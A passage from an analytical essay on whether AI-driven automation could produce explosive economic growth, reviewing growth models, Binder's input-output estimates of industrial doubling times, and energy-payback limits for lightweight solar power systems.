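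There could still be a large temporary burst. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. The ratio also varies by field. It is about 5 for semiconductors and above 1 for software, so research on computers might sustain itself even if research in general could not. The virtual researchers might also invent the robots needed to automate production.

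When both production and research are automated, growth can become hyperbolic, meaning the growth rate rises so fast that modeled output becomes infinite at a finite date. A Cobb-Douglas resource with a share below 5% does not prevent this, but a resource with an elasticity of substitution below one does, because output is eventually limited to ZW and can grow only as fast as research raises Z. If the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough, that growth also slows, even with every researcher automated. Trammell and Korinek still expect a substantial period of accelerating growth first, since the slowdown begins only once the resource takes a large share of income.

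### Epoch AI's changing assessment

In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu, who worked at the research group Epoch AI, examined whether land, energy or other inputs would prevent "explosive growth", defined as growth in world output of more than 30% a year. They compared 44,000 terawatts of sunlight with 40 terawatts of energy use and concluded that energy supply could grow by three orders of magnitude. Their sunlight figure is too low and their energy use figure too high, and the true ratio is close to four orders of magnitude. They found that land use could grow by about two orders of magnitude, because towns and cities cover only 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land.

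They therefore considered a hundredfold increase in output possible even if industry became no more efficient. At 30% a year, that would take about 18 years, so the limits would leave room for explosive growth if automation arrived quickly. In their model, growth accelerates as long as the inputs that investment can increase account for more than 68% of production, and natural resources now account for far less than the remaining 32%. They judged it "unlikely" that scarce inputs would block explosive growth, and put the odds of explosive growth this century at about even.

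Two years later, Epoch AI had become less worried about bottlenecks. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) described lessons from GATE, the group's simulation of AI investment and automation. In its standard version, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and 30% a year once it can do 50% to 70%. When Potlogea and Ho added three obstacles, including investors' uncertainty and workers' inability to change jobs, growth still reached 12% when AI could do 40% of tasks.

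This is only weak evidence that bottlenecks don't matter. The same model put the optimal investment in AI for 2025 at $25 trillion, about fifty times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate project, and predicted growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho considered extremely unlikely. It also doesn't model robotics separately, though any industrial explosion depends on robotics. Potlogea and Ho were moderately optimistic and argued against confidence in either direction.

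Philip Trammell, now a researcher at Epoch AI, is more cautious about GDP. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026), he gives about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply permanently holds back GDP before its growth rate has risen tenfold. His candidates include natural resources, beaches, historical artefacts and human company.

### An economy limited by computing power

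Some models replace land with computing power as the scarce input. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI can do every kind of work if it has enough computing power, Q. He separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy, from accessory work, such as fine dining, which an economy can do without and still grow. In his model, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, and output becomes proportional to Q plus the computing power needed to replace all human workers. As Q increases, the second term becomes negligible, and output grows at the same rate as Q.

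If AI also does research, output grows 1 + 1/β times as fast as computing power. Bloom and colleagues estimate that 1/β is about a third, so output would grow about a third faster than computing power. Growth would not be explosive unless growth in computing power were.

Restrepo assumes that Q can grow without limit, but does not explain what makes it grow. He cites an estimate that the world's computing capacity might eventually rise from 10^21 operations a second to 10^54. The Sun's energy could supply about 13 of those 33 orders of magnitude if computers stayed as efficient as they are today and used the same share of energy. The rest would have to come from more efficient computers, a larger share of energy for computing, or other stars. If Q stopped growing, output in his model would stop growing too. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) finds that, with a ceiling on Q, people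 could keep some work permanently because the computing power needed to replace them would be worth more in other uses.

### The sceptics' case

Sceptics argue that some essential input, not necessarily a natural resource, will not scale. Jones and Tonetti treat each task as a possible weak link and use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. On that assumption, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by less than 2%. If AI did a third of the economy's work with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by less than a fifth. If automation continues at its historical pace, their simulated growth rate reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have, growth explodes, but not until about 2060.

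In these static calculations, displaced workers and machines stay where they are. Erdil and Besiroglu, like Binder, let them move to the remaining tasks. If a tenth of tasks are not automated and the elasticity is 0.5, output rises tenfold under Jones and Tonetti's method and a hundredfold under Erdil and Besiroglu's.

In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder replies that a forecast of slow growth amounts to a forecast that full automation will not happen, which is a claim about technology rather than economics. Rapid physical growth requires less than full automation. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which the stock of machines grows rapidly because machines can build more machines, even though people are still needed to produce consumer goods and services. A permanent shortage of nurses or teachers would hold back GDP, but it would not stop robots from making steel and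 solar panels.

In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), the economist Samuel Hammond objects that steady growth in these models requires α to be exactly one, and that growth eventually fades if α is even slightly smaller. He is right about the mathematics, but with α at 0.95 the fading takes dozens of doublings, so a physical limit would come first. He also argues that faster growth would end sooner, which agrees with the two-stage example. His other main objection is that people have only 24 hours a day to consume things, and that owners who kept building machines without customers would make losses. In effect, he is arguing that s would fall, and the models can't rule this out because most of them take s as given.

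Daron Acemoglu's forecasts are among the lowest. He expects AI to add less than 2% to American GDP over ten years and less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Aghion and Bunel questioned some of his data choices and estimated that AI would add 0.7 points a year to productivity growth. Both forecasts cover one decade of partial automation, so neither conflicts with the models of an economy in which machines do everything.

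Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, expects many small obstacles to add up. In *The Great Inflection*, his 2023 debate with Besiroglu, he lists scarce materials, missing data, slow experiments, regulation and crops that take a season to grow. Besiroglu answers that a resource can stop rapid growth only if it is vital, if even advanced technology cannot replace it, and if no effort could increase its supply about tenfold. Copper probably does not meet these conditions, since aluminium can replace it in most cables. But a tenfold increase is too small to support the largest claims about an overhang. A vital, irreplaceable resource whose supply could grow tenfold and no further would not meet the third condition, yet it would stop growth after little more than three doublings.

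### Why GDP can mislead

Statisticians calculate real GDP growth by multiplying each good's output growth by its share of spending and adding up the results. Goods with a 1% share therefore add only one percentage point to GDP growth even if their output doubles every year.

The quantity of AI output is already growing much faster than spending on it. *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026), a Bank of Canada paper, estimates that American spending on computing for AI grew by over 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, while AI output, adjusted for quality, grew by over 2,000% a year. These estimates imply that the price of a given amount of AI work fell by about 90% a year.

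Erdil and Besiroglu thought it unlikely that statistical agencies would miss an economic explosion, but Trammell argues that even perfect GDP statistics could miss one. He imagines an economy that produces only food, with output growing by 5% a year, until someone invents the string quartet, whose output grows by 1% a year. People already have plenty to eat, so they spend more and more of their money on music, and GDP growth falls towards 1%. They have just as much food as before and music as well, yet GDP grows more slowly than if nobody had invented the quartet. In the same way, robots could multiply rapidly while people spent most of their money on beaches and live performances, and the increase in robots would barely show up in GDP growth.

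Trammell recommends different measures for different purposes, and suggests using energy consumption to measure how quickly civilisation is using up its resources. This measure is also imperfect, because a more efficient machine does the same work with less energy, but falling prices do not distort it.

### What the models can and cannot settle

In growth models, if machines can make all the machines they need, output can grow exponentially without new technology. That exponential growth has to end if production also needs a resource in fixed supply. Both results hold across many versions of the theory, so a critic has to dispute the assumptions.

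The models are much less useful for deciding which assumptions are true. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) assumes a schedule on which AI takes over work, and describes that schedule as the largest real-world uncertainty. Past data may not help much either. Jones and Tonetti ran three versions of their model in which automation continues at its historical pace. In one, machines eventually do every task and growth explodes. In another, 3% of tasks always need people and growth falls to a low rate. Income paths are indistinguishable for the first 75 years, so even decades of accurate statistics might not show which version was right.

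Similar doubts apply to the elasticity of substitution. Economists estimate it from ordinary price changes, and their estimates may not hold in an economy a thousand times larger. A is easier to investigate because it depends on how much equipment, energy and time a set of factories needs to build another set like itself, and existing factories provide evidence about all three.

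## How fast automated industry could double with known methods

Governments already collect much of the evidence on how long a set of factories would take to build another set like itself. Input-output tables record what each industry buys from every other industry in a year. For example, they show the electricity, ore and machining that go into aluminium, and the aluminium that goes into aircraft. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to Binder, Leontief used his tables in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how quickly American industry could return to war production.

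### An economy with two industries

A simple model economy makes only steel and machines, with robots counted among the machines. Each machine in a steel mill produces 20 tonnes of steel a year. Each machine in a machine factory builds two new machines a year, using 15 tonnes of steel for each. A tenth of all machines wear out every year, and nobody consumes anything. If this economy has 100 machines, it grows fastest when 60 make steel and 40 make machines.

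| | Steel mills | Machine works | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines in use | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Steel used in a year | 0 | 1,200 tonnes | 1,200 tonnes |
| Output in a year | 1,200 tonnes of steel | 80 machines | – |
| Machines that wear out in a year | 6 | 4 | 10 |

For every 100 machines in use, the works build 80 a year. Ten of those replace worn-out machines, so the stock grows by 70. Growing continuously at 70% a year, it doubles in about a year. Growth is slower with any other split. With 50 machines in the works, there is only enough steel for 67 new machines, and with 30, the works can build only 60.

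This maximum is the Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can expand if it reinvests all its output in the best proportions. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate it for any number of industries. The equation is

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

where x lists each industry's yearly output, Ax is the output that industries use up in production, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and gBx is the new equipment that growth at rate g requires. For machines in the example, the equation reads 80 = 0 + 10 + 100g, which gives g = 0.7. With 400 industries, a computer has to solve 400 such equations together.

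### Four hundred American industries

In Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder solved this equation for the United States, using 2017 tables covering 398 industries. He combined them with official estimates of private firms' equipment and buildings, worth about $27 trillion, and added $7 trillion of roads, water systems and public power utilities. Equipment typically loses 10 to 20% of its value a year, and buildings lose 2 to 4%. He held technology fixed apart from automation.

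Binder first estimated that the economy would double in 1.1 years if labour were free and factories kept their present hours. Many plants are idle for part of the week, so running them longer would yield more output from the same equipment. He expects robot factories to run between the round-the-clock schedule of a wartime emergency, which still allows for maintenance, and a theoretical maximum with no stops.

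Binder next estimated the cost of the machines that would replace workers. He assumed that a mass-produced humanoid robot would cost $30,000. It could work nearly all 8,760 hours in a year, about as many as four people. At $30 an hour, its work would be worth some $260,000 a year, so it would pay for itself in six weeks. Replacing any worker, manual or not, would also require a share of a data centre. Binder used an estimate that a quadrillion operations a second might match a human brain. On that figure, a server with eight of today's AI chips, costing $425,000 with its building and power supply, could replace about 130 workers.

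The table gives the resulting growth rates per year, with doubling times in brackets.

| How long factories run | Free labour | Robots and computing at the assumed cost | Robots and computing at ten times that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present hours | 61% (1.1 years) | 56% (1.2 years) | 33% (2.1 years) |
| Full capacity within present shifts | 77% (0.9 years) | 72% (1.0 years) | 42% (1.7 years) |
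| Emergency hours | 85% (0.8 years) | 79% (0.9 years) | 46% (1.5 years) |
| Every hour of the week | 138% (0.5 years) | 126% (0.55 years) | 69% (1.0 years) |

The claim that an automated economy could double in about a year comes from the middle column. In Binder's own figures, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips cuts the growth rate by about two-fifths, although he writes in his August 2026 essay that even this increase would not change the rate significantly. The expensive case is also far from extreme, since by his account humanoid robots now cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, and plausible estimates of the computing power that matches a brain span four orders of magnitude.

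In an economy growing at the maximum rate, construction would rise from 5% of output today to 20%, machinery from 1% to 17%, and primary metals from less than 1% to 7%, while robot makers and data centres together would account for less than 2%. The result does not depend on features unique to American industry. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation with coarser tables for 18 wealthy countries. After he excluded Ireland and the United Kingdom because of faulty data, the growth rates ranged from 39% a year in Germany to 68% in France.

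### Costs and delays

Binder then tested what would happen if mining became more expensive, construction took time, or industry stopped using fossil fuels. Each row below changes one assumption in the emergency-hours case, which starts at 79% a year.

| Change | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 11 months |
| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines need ten times the equipment | 77% | 11 months |
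| All mining, oil and gas need twice the equipment | 70% | 12 months |
| All mining, oil and gas need ten times the equipment | 32% | 26 months |
| Structures start work six months late, equipment five weeks late | 66% | 13 months |
| Structures start work two years late, equipment six months late | 46% | 18 months |
| Nuclear power, at projected 2030 costs | 50% | 17 months |
| Solar power with four-hour batteries, at projected 2030 costs | 45% | 18 months |
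| Solar power with four-hour batteries, at 2023 costs | 37% | 22 months |

Metals barely affect the result because mines account for so little of the equipment that growth requires. Most of the slowdown in the costlier mining cases comes from oil and gas, so Binder then modeled an economy that runs on electricity.

Delays matter much more in a fast-growing economy than in today's. Suppose every new machine in the two-industry economy waits six months before it starts work. The machines that start today were made when the economy was smaller, so there are fewer of them relative to the present stock. The equation becomes (g + 0.1)e^(0.5g) = 0.8, and growth falls from 70% to 52% a year, a doubling every 16 months. Binder expects robot crews to put up factories in three to six months. Tesla's factory in Shanghai took 168 days, though most factories take one or two years. The average delay is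 about half the construction time because builders install materials gradually.

He modeled electrification by replacing fossil fuels in every industry and assuming that one unit of electricity does the work of three units of fuel. The solar figures are somewhat optimistic because they assume factories run around the clock with only four hours of storage, which can't carry a factory through the night. Batteries already account for most of the slowdown. Without them, solar power at 2030 costs would allow growth of 68% a year.

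When Binder combined doubled mining and fuel costs with short delays, the economy grew by 59% a year at emergency hours and 95% with no stops, doubling every nine to fourteen months. He meant the doubled costs to cover both poorer ores and the switch from fossil fuels. Doubling seems too small an allowance for both, because solar power with batteries slows growth considerably more than doubled mining costs do. With the same delays, the solar case grows by about 40% a year, doubling every 21 months.

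These rates also assume that people reinvest all output. Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months, as would the goods and services going to people. This is close to what the 79% rate implies before accounting for delays and costlier mining. With both included, a similar level of saving would give a doubling time of 2.2 years at emergency hours and a little over three years on solar power. That is still roughly ten times faster than the growth of world energy use since the 1950s.

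### Starting from today's economy

The Von Neumann rate applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The United States has too many shops and offices and too few factories that make machines, so its growth would start below that rate.

For example, suppose the two-industry economy starts with 90 machines in the mills and ten in the works, and people use 1,500 of the 1,800 tonnes of steel for cars and houses. The works build 20 machines a year, half of them replacements. If people keep using 1,500 tonnes and everything else goes into growth, steel output takes 3.5 years to double, then 1.5 years to double again and 1.2 years to double a third time. Machine output first doubles within 18 months because it starts so low.

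Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* follows the same process through 71 American industries. Binder computed the fastest growth path that never reduces anyone's present consumption. He treats the output of utilities, mainly electricity, as the best single measure of the economy's size because every industry needs energy. Utilities are also the slowest of the important industries to expand, since power plants need so much equipment and the economy already makes a great deal of electricity.

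| Assumptions | Electricity doubles after | Doubles again after |
|---|---|---|
| Present hours | 4.3 years | 6.2 years |
| Emergency hours | 2.4 years | 3.8 years |
| Emergency hours, half-year delays, half of output invested | 4.3 years | 6.6 years |

The first and third rows match the summary in the August essay, that electricity would double in about four years and then again in another two. If people invested only 30% of output and new equipment took a year to start working, the first doubling would take 6.7 years. Saving more than about 70% would not help, because the machinery and metal industries could not absorb the extra investment. Dismantling offices and shops for parts would save a few months at most.

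A simpler calculation in Part 2 suggests that rapid growth doesn't require a large initial investment. If investors put 13% of American GDP into a separate automated sector each year, total output would double in about five years. If they put in only 0.1%, it would take about twelve. Cutting the investment by a factor of 130 adds only about seven years because the automated sector can soon fund its growth from its own output.

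Binder's model artificially assumes that mature robots are available on the first day and that investors immediately choose the best path. A real transition would probably lose time to mistakes and early construction problems. But industry may already have begun to shift towards machinery and power plants by the time robots can do all the work.

### Older and leaner methods

Firms chose their present methods when labour was expensive. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how much faster industry could grow if firms reconsidered those choices, using only methods that exist or once existed. Factories without people don't need offices, drivers' cabs or payroll departments. Without these, industry could grow 88% a year if all construction were as fast as the fastest projects so far. Cheaper equipment with a shorter life would also help, as it does in Binder's solar design.

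The growth rate Binder calculates from American tables, assuming free labour, has more than halved since 1947. Over those decades, firms replaced workers with machinery, which raised output per worker but also the amount of equipment behind each tonne of steel. When labour is cheap, a 1947 mill with fifty workers and little machinery may be a better model than a modern mill with five workers and a lot of machinery. Binder found 97 goods that he could compare across at least some of the tables from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017, and used a computer to choose the best method for each.

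His central estimate after these changes is growth of 100 to 200% a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. The lower end is easier to defend, because removing the facilities for people, and borrowing old methods only for goods measured in physical units such as tonnes, gives 112%. The figures near the top rely partly on guesses by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, about how much lighter engineers could make each kind of equipment. Those guesses aren't based on measurements. Part 3 also assumes no regulatory delay in construction.

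### Two rougher estimates

Davidson and Hadshar reached a similar doubling time with much less data in Forethought's 2025 note on the industrial explosion. Their first method compares what factories produce with what they are worth. American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so they would need about two years to produce value equal to that capital, or closer to 18 months with compounding. Davidson and Hadshar expected savings from round-the-clock operation to outweigh the cost of labour, and thought that better management by AI might shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Their final estimate was a year or less.

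This method leaves out the mines, power stations and railways that factories depend on, which would also have to double. Input-output tables include them. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the approach, so its agreement with Binder's study is not independent confirmation.

Davidson and Hadshar's second method estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night under expert direction might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year, and would repay a cost of $100,000 in five months. But that cost is based on the robot maker spreading the cost of its factory over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, the maker would constantly need new factories and would have only about a year to recover the cost of each. Davidson and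 Hadshar therefore lengthened the estimate to between one and two years, then halved it to allow for free AI labour in design and management.

They gave this second method less weight, and Binder's study supports that choice. In it, robots pay for themselves in six weeks, but the economy still takes about a year to double because robots are a small part of the equipment it has to copy. After considering how conditions might differ in practice, Davidson and Hadshar concluded that early doublings would take "a few years, rather than months or decades". The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each had periods of doubling about every two years.

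### A tenfold gain before the robots

Davidson and Hadshar multiply three factors to get the tenfold gain they expect from human labour directed by AI. Output might double if workers wore phones with cameras and microphones so that AI could watch and advise them as they worked. Running firms better might triple it, and moving office workers into manual jobs might double it again.

The factor of three for better-run firms looks much too high given the evidence in Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. In a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile produces about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs. Binder attributes only about a third of that gap to things AI could improve, such as management and research, which leaves a gain of little more than a tenth. Davidson and Hadshar compare the average with the very best firms, but that can't explain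 such a large difference. Their factors also overlap, since good firms are productive partly because they employ good workers. Doubling the number of manual workers would also require more machines, or at least night shifts on the existing ones. A gain of two or three times seems easier to defend than ten.

### Could chips hold everything back?

Every robot in these calculations needs advanced chips, which are made in some of the most complicated factories in the world. A critic could accept that steelworks and machine shops might double every year but doubt that chip plants, and the few firms that equip them, could do the same.

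Replying to this objection online as djbinder, Binder argued that chip production is a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, even if computing is expensive, and that a larger chip industry could make up for long construction times. Part 3 offers some support, because the growth rate for the whole economy hardly changed when Binder gave chip plants their own delays, including 90 days to process each silicon wafer and extra time to bring a new plant into service.

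However, Binder acknowledged in the same reply that he had not examined chips in detail and that a larger sector might hide a bottleneck. There is good reason to suspect this, because his model of the transition has only 71 industries and does not separate chips from other electronics. Even the detailed tables rely on capital figures for about 70 broad groups, so a chip plant gets the same ratio of equipment to output as electronics manufacturing in general, although real chip plants are unusually expensive. Binder also conceded that computing costs a thousand times higher would slow growth considerably, though he expects such costs to fall quickly.

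80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports that the number of AI chips produced is doubling roughly every year. Some of that growth can come from switching existing plants from other chips to AI chips, but this stops working once AI chips dominate the industry. In Part 4 of his series, on energy, Binder writes that robots and chips may constrain growth more than power or raw materials. On present evidence, chips are unlikely to set the long-run growth rate at his assumed costs, but they could well delay the first few doublings.

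### Tasks that resist automation

In an input-output table, each industry uses its inputs in fixed proportions. In growth theory terms, the elasticity of substitution is zero, so if robots could not do one essential job in steelmaking, no other input could replace it in the calculation. The objection that machines cannot do some tasks is therefore more serious here than in most growth models.

For jobs in mines, mills and machine works, Binder relies on his argument that people freed from other work could do the tasks not yet automated until production had grown about twentyfold. At his growth rates, that would take about five years, or somewhat longer with the slow start from today's economy. Engineers would have that long to automate the last 5% of tasks, and workers would have less time to retrain for them. He also argues that slow adoption by firms would only delay the explosion by a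 few years. This is reasonable if the obstacle is unfamiliarity, but less so if robots turn out to be unreliable at particular jobs.

### Dollars and tonnes

Price changes alone do not affect the result, even though the tables record dollars and a machine factory needs tonnes of steel. If the price of steel doubled in the two-industry economy, the mills' output and the steel in each machine would both be worth twice as much. These changes would cancel out, and growth would remain 70% a year. Part 3's historical tables likewise give the same growth rate in 1963 or 2017 prices.

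Dollar figures are misleading when they don't correspond to a consistent quantity of goods. Ireland appears able to double its economy in seven months because multinational companies report profits there that they earned with equipment elsewhere. The tables also combine different products under one heading, and official depreciation includes the value a machine loses when a better model appears, even if the machine still works. Including that loss makes the growth rate too low, since Binder's economy has no better models. The similar results from 16 countries suggest that accounting problems do not greatly distort the overall figure, though they could hide a shortage of one specialised product.

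### Possible growth and likely growth

Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about the series in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* Someone who reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". This is fair, because every growth rate in the series assumes that machines can already do all the work. Industrial accounts cannot be used to predict whether or when that will happen, or how much output people would choose to reinvest, which changes the doubling time by about a factor of two.

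At 2017 rates of output, American factories, mines and power stations produced enough in a year or two to replace themselves, using ordinary equipment and following ordinary building and safety rules. The accounts are therefore strong evidence that heavy industry is not inherently slow to reproduce.

The tables are a less reliable guide to growth over many doublings, because they describe industry at one size. Binder had to estimate separately how costs would change as ores became poorer and fuel ran short. Four or five doublings might take six to ten years from today's economy. Industry would then be 16 to 32 times larger and would probably be using methods that no statistical agency has recorded.

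## How fast it could double at the physical limits

Statistics about today's factories cannot show how fast industry could grow with better methods, but physics still sets limits. The easiest one to calculate comes from the energy needed to build a power supply. Energy payback time is the time a power source must run to yield the energy that was spent on building it. Suppose a solar farm pays back in 100 days. If all its electricity goes into building more solar farms, the stock grows by 1% a day and doubles every 69 days. In general,

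g ≤ 1/T

where T is the payback time. Even if robots, land and factories cost nothing, the power supply could not grow faster than this. An economy could outpace its power supply for a while by burning coal or wasting less electricity, but not for many doublings.

Solar panels now generate the energy used to make them in about a year, according to the *Photovoltaics Report* (2026) from Fraunhofer ISE, a German solar research institute. The time depends heavily on location. pv magazine's *India offers fastest energy payback for rooftop PV* (2021) gives 0.44 years for a rooftop system in India and 1.42 years for the same system in Canada. Recovering the energy in one year would allow a doubling every eight months at best.

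Estimates of energy payback time usually credit solar panels with the fuel that power stations would have burned to make the same electricity, which shortens it. *Photovoltaics beyond the panel* (Beck, 2026) counts only the electricity. Per kilowatt of peak capacity, a large solar plant in central Europe takes 2.0 to 2.2 megawatt-hours to build and generates 1.1 to 1.2 megawatt-hours a year, so it generates the energy used to build it in 1.7 to 2 years. In Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates a similar 1.6 years from American industrial tables. In an economy running on today's solar panels, no other industry he lists has a payback time of more than a month for its own output, so power is the obvious place to look for faster growth.

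### The least energy that a material can take

Iron ore is iron bound to oxygen, and separating them takes energy. Thermodynamics sets a minimum, called the Gibbs free energy of the reaction, which is about 6.6 megajoules (MJ) per kilogram for iron and 29 for aluminium. No invention can get below this minimum, because people could then make the metal, let it turn back into ore, and end up with more useful energy than they started with.

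The best steelworks and aluminium smelters already use about twice the minimum energy, and Binder notes that this ratio has barely changed in decades. Getting closer to the minimum usually takes extra equipment to recover heat, and a fast-growing economy would have to copy that equipment too. Other materials have more room for improvement. Copper's minimum is below zero because its usual ore contains sulphur that releases energy as it oxidises, and most of the energy used to produce it goes into crushing rock. But for steel and aluminium, perfect processes would only halve the energy per kilogram, so a much shorter payback time requires a power system that weighs much less.

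### A power system built to last a year

Binder calculated the metal needs of the lightest solar power system he could design that would work for one year. He preferred solar to nuclear power because nuclear plants are large and slow to build. His panel is a plastic film that robots would unroll across the ground and staple down. It contains two layers of perovskite, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick, between plastic sheets and moisture barriers. It weighs 100 grams per square metre, slightly more than office paper, compared with about 11 kilograms per square metre for an ordinary panel.

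Making a square metre of this film would take 4.1 MJ. Beck's figures imply roughly 860 MJ for a square metre of today's panels, about 200 times as much. Most of the improvement in payback time comes from this difference, so the estimate depends heavily on whether such a thin film can survive outdoors for a year.

Copper cables carry the current to a converter in the middle of each hectare, which raises the voltage for long-distance transmission. Engineers today would use silicon carbide switches in the converter, but silicon carbide crystals grow too slowly for an economy that doubles every few weeks, so Binder uses ordinary silicon, which makes the converter heavier. Bare aluminium wires on steel towers carry the power to factories.

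Storage is harder to make light because the strength of chemical bonds limits how much energy a material can hold. Bond strength also determines how much energy it takes to make the material, so most batteries take far more energy to build than they can store. The exception is a battery whose main ingredient takes almost no energy to produce. Binder's iron-air battery, for example, turns iron ore into metal as it charges and rusts the iron as it discharges. It takes 3.8 MJ to build for each megajoule it can deliver per cycle, and it returns only 55% of the electricity put into it.

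The table gives the payback time in days at different distances between the solar farm and its users. The last column assumes that making each material takes only the thermodynamic minimum energy.

| Distance | No storage | With storage | With storage, at minimum energies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 1.7 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| 100 km | 2.7 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| 500 km | 6.7 | 7.2 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 km | 12.3 | 10.4 | 3.4 |
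| 3,000 km | 43.1 | 28.4 | 9.9 |

Over long distances, batteries save more energy than they require. Without them, the line must be thick enough to carry the midday peak but sits unused all night, so it needs about 2.5 times as much conductor as a line carrying a steady flow. At 3,000 km, the line accounts for most of the energy with or without batteries, so a fast-growing economy would put its factories next to its solar farms.

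### From ten days to sixteen

The calculation for 1,000 km with storage assumes a good site, which receives an average of 200 watts of sunlight per square metre over day and night. Panels that are 25% efficient deliver 40 watts per square metre after losing a fifth of their output to dirt, heat and wiring. At 4.1 MJ per square metre, the film therefore takes 0.10 MJ per watt of average output. The batteries and the line also lose power, so each watt that reaches a factory needs about one and a half times as much panel.

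| Part | Energy to build, MJ per watt delivered |
|---|---|
| Panels | 0.154 |
| Cables and converters | 0.073 |
| Transmission line | 0.499 |
| Batteries, about 12 hours' supply | 0.174 |
| Total | 0.900 |

Each watt supplies one joule per second, so the system must run for 900,000 seconds, or 10.4 days, to produce this much energy. If growth required nothing else, the system could double every 7.2 days.

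Materials also take time to process. Refining copper electrically takes about a week, but little of the system's energy goes into copper. A field that robots finish at sunset produces nothing until morning, and this matters more. On average, builders spend the energy 2.4 days before the power starts to flow. Growth makes this delay costly, just as it does for delays in construction. With a delay of L days, the condition becomes

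gTe^(gL) = 1

and the shortest doubling time rises from 7.2 to 8.7 days.

Building the factories that make these parts also takes energy. Normally this hardly matters, because an aluminium smelter spreads its construction energy over decades of output. But in a growing economy the average age of equipment is only about 1/g, where g is the growth rate. If industry doubles every fortnight, most smelters are less than three weeks old and have produced little output over which to spread that energy.

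Binder's smelting cell shows how to account for this. The cell takes 2.6 million MJ to build, and 62 million MJ go into the aluminium it makes in a year, so it must run for about 16 days before its metal has taken as much energy as the cell itself. The aluminium contributes 3.0 days to the system's payback time. Multiplying the two gives about 46, in units of days squared. The same calculation for all 36 processes gives a total of 154, and the payback time becomes 10.4 + 154g. Ignoring delays for the moment, growth must satisfy

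g(10.4 + 154g) = 1

which gives g = 0.054 per day, or a doubling every 13 days. Factories therefore add about eight days to the payback time. With processing delays and the two to five weeks that it takes to build each factory, the doubling time rises to 16 days.

| Design | Doubling time from payback alone | With factories | With factories and delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 km, no storage | 1.2 days | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
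| 0 km, with storage | 3.0 days | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 km, no storage | 8.5 days | 19 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 km, with storage | 7.2 days | 13 days | 16 days |

These figures assume that materials move instantly from one plant to the next. When Binder added delays of up to twelve days to every movement, the shortest doubling time stayed between about ten days and a month. Shulman had reached a similar figure, about a month, by a looser argument in his 80,000 Hours interview. Thin-film panels in equatorial deserts already generate the energy used to make them in about two-thirds of a year, and he expected roughly another tenfold improvement.

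### How far to trust the design

Nobody has built this system, and parts of it are well beyond what engineers have demonstrated. The battery needs a catalyst that lasts a year, but tests of it have run for only hundreds of hours. Claude helped design the system and estimated each factory's size and construction time. Most factories in the design are lighter than their present-day equivalents. With equipment as heavy as today's, the 1,000 km system would double in 32 days instead of 13, even before adding delays.

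Even with large errors in these estimates, growth would still be faster than today's. If every component took ten times as much energy as Binder estimates, the doubling time before delays would be 81 days. The calculation also assumes that all electricity goes to building more power supply and the factories needed to produce it. If half went to robots, computers and people, the 13-day doubling time would become 21 days.

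Storage is probably the weakest part. Beck calculates energy return, the electricity a system delivers over its life divided by the energy needed to build and maintain it. A central European fleet of wind turbines and solar panels returns 10.7 to 16 times the energy invested if it doesn't have to supply power continuously. With 24 hours of battery storage, it returns only 0.7 to 2.3 times, so it might not repay the energy invested. Binder's batteries avoid this because they are much lighter than the usual kinds. If they took ten times as much energy to build, the payback time at 1,000 km would rise from ten days to about four weeks.

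Beck also points out that batteries that cycle daily do not cover long periods of weak wind and sun. Binder's twelve hours of battery storage would get a desert site through the night, but not through a week of cloud or a northern winter. Factories would have to shut down in bad weather or stay in reliably sunny places. Robots make shutdowns easier to arrange, but idle equipment slows growth.

The one-year lifetime is a fairly minor problem because the system recovers the energy used to build it in 10.4 days. Over its life it returns 35 times that energy, the same ratio as a system that lasts 30 years and takes ten months to recover its energy, but its shorter payback time allows growth about 30 times faster. Once growth stopped, rebuilding the system every year would take only about 3% of its output, plus whatever is needed to maintain the factories.

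### What algae, flies and rats can tell us

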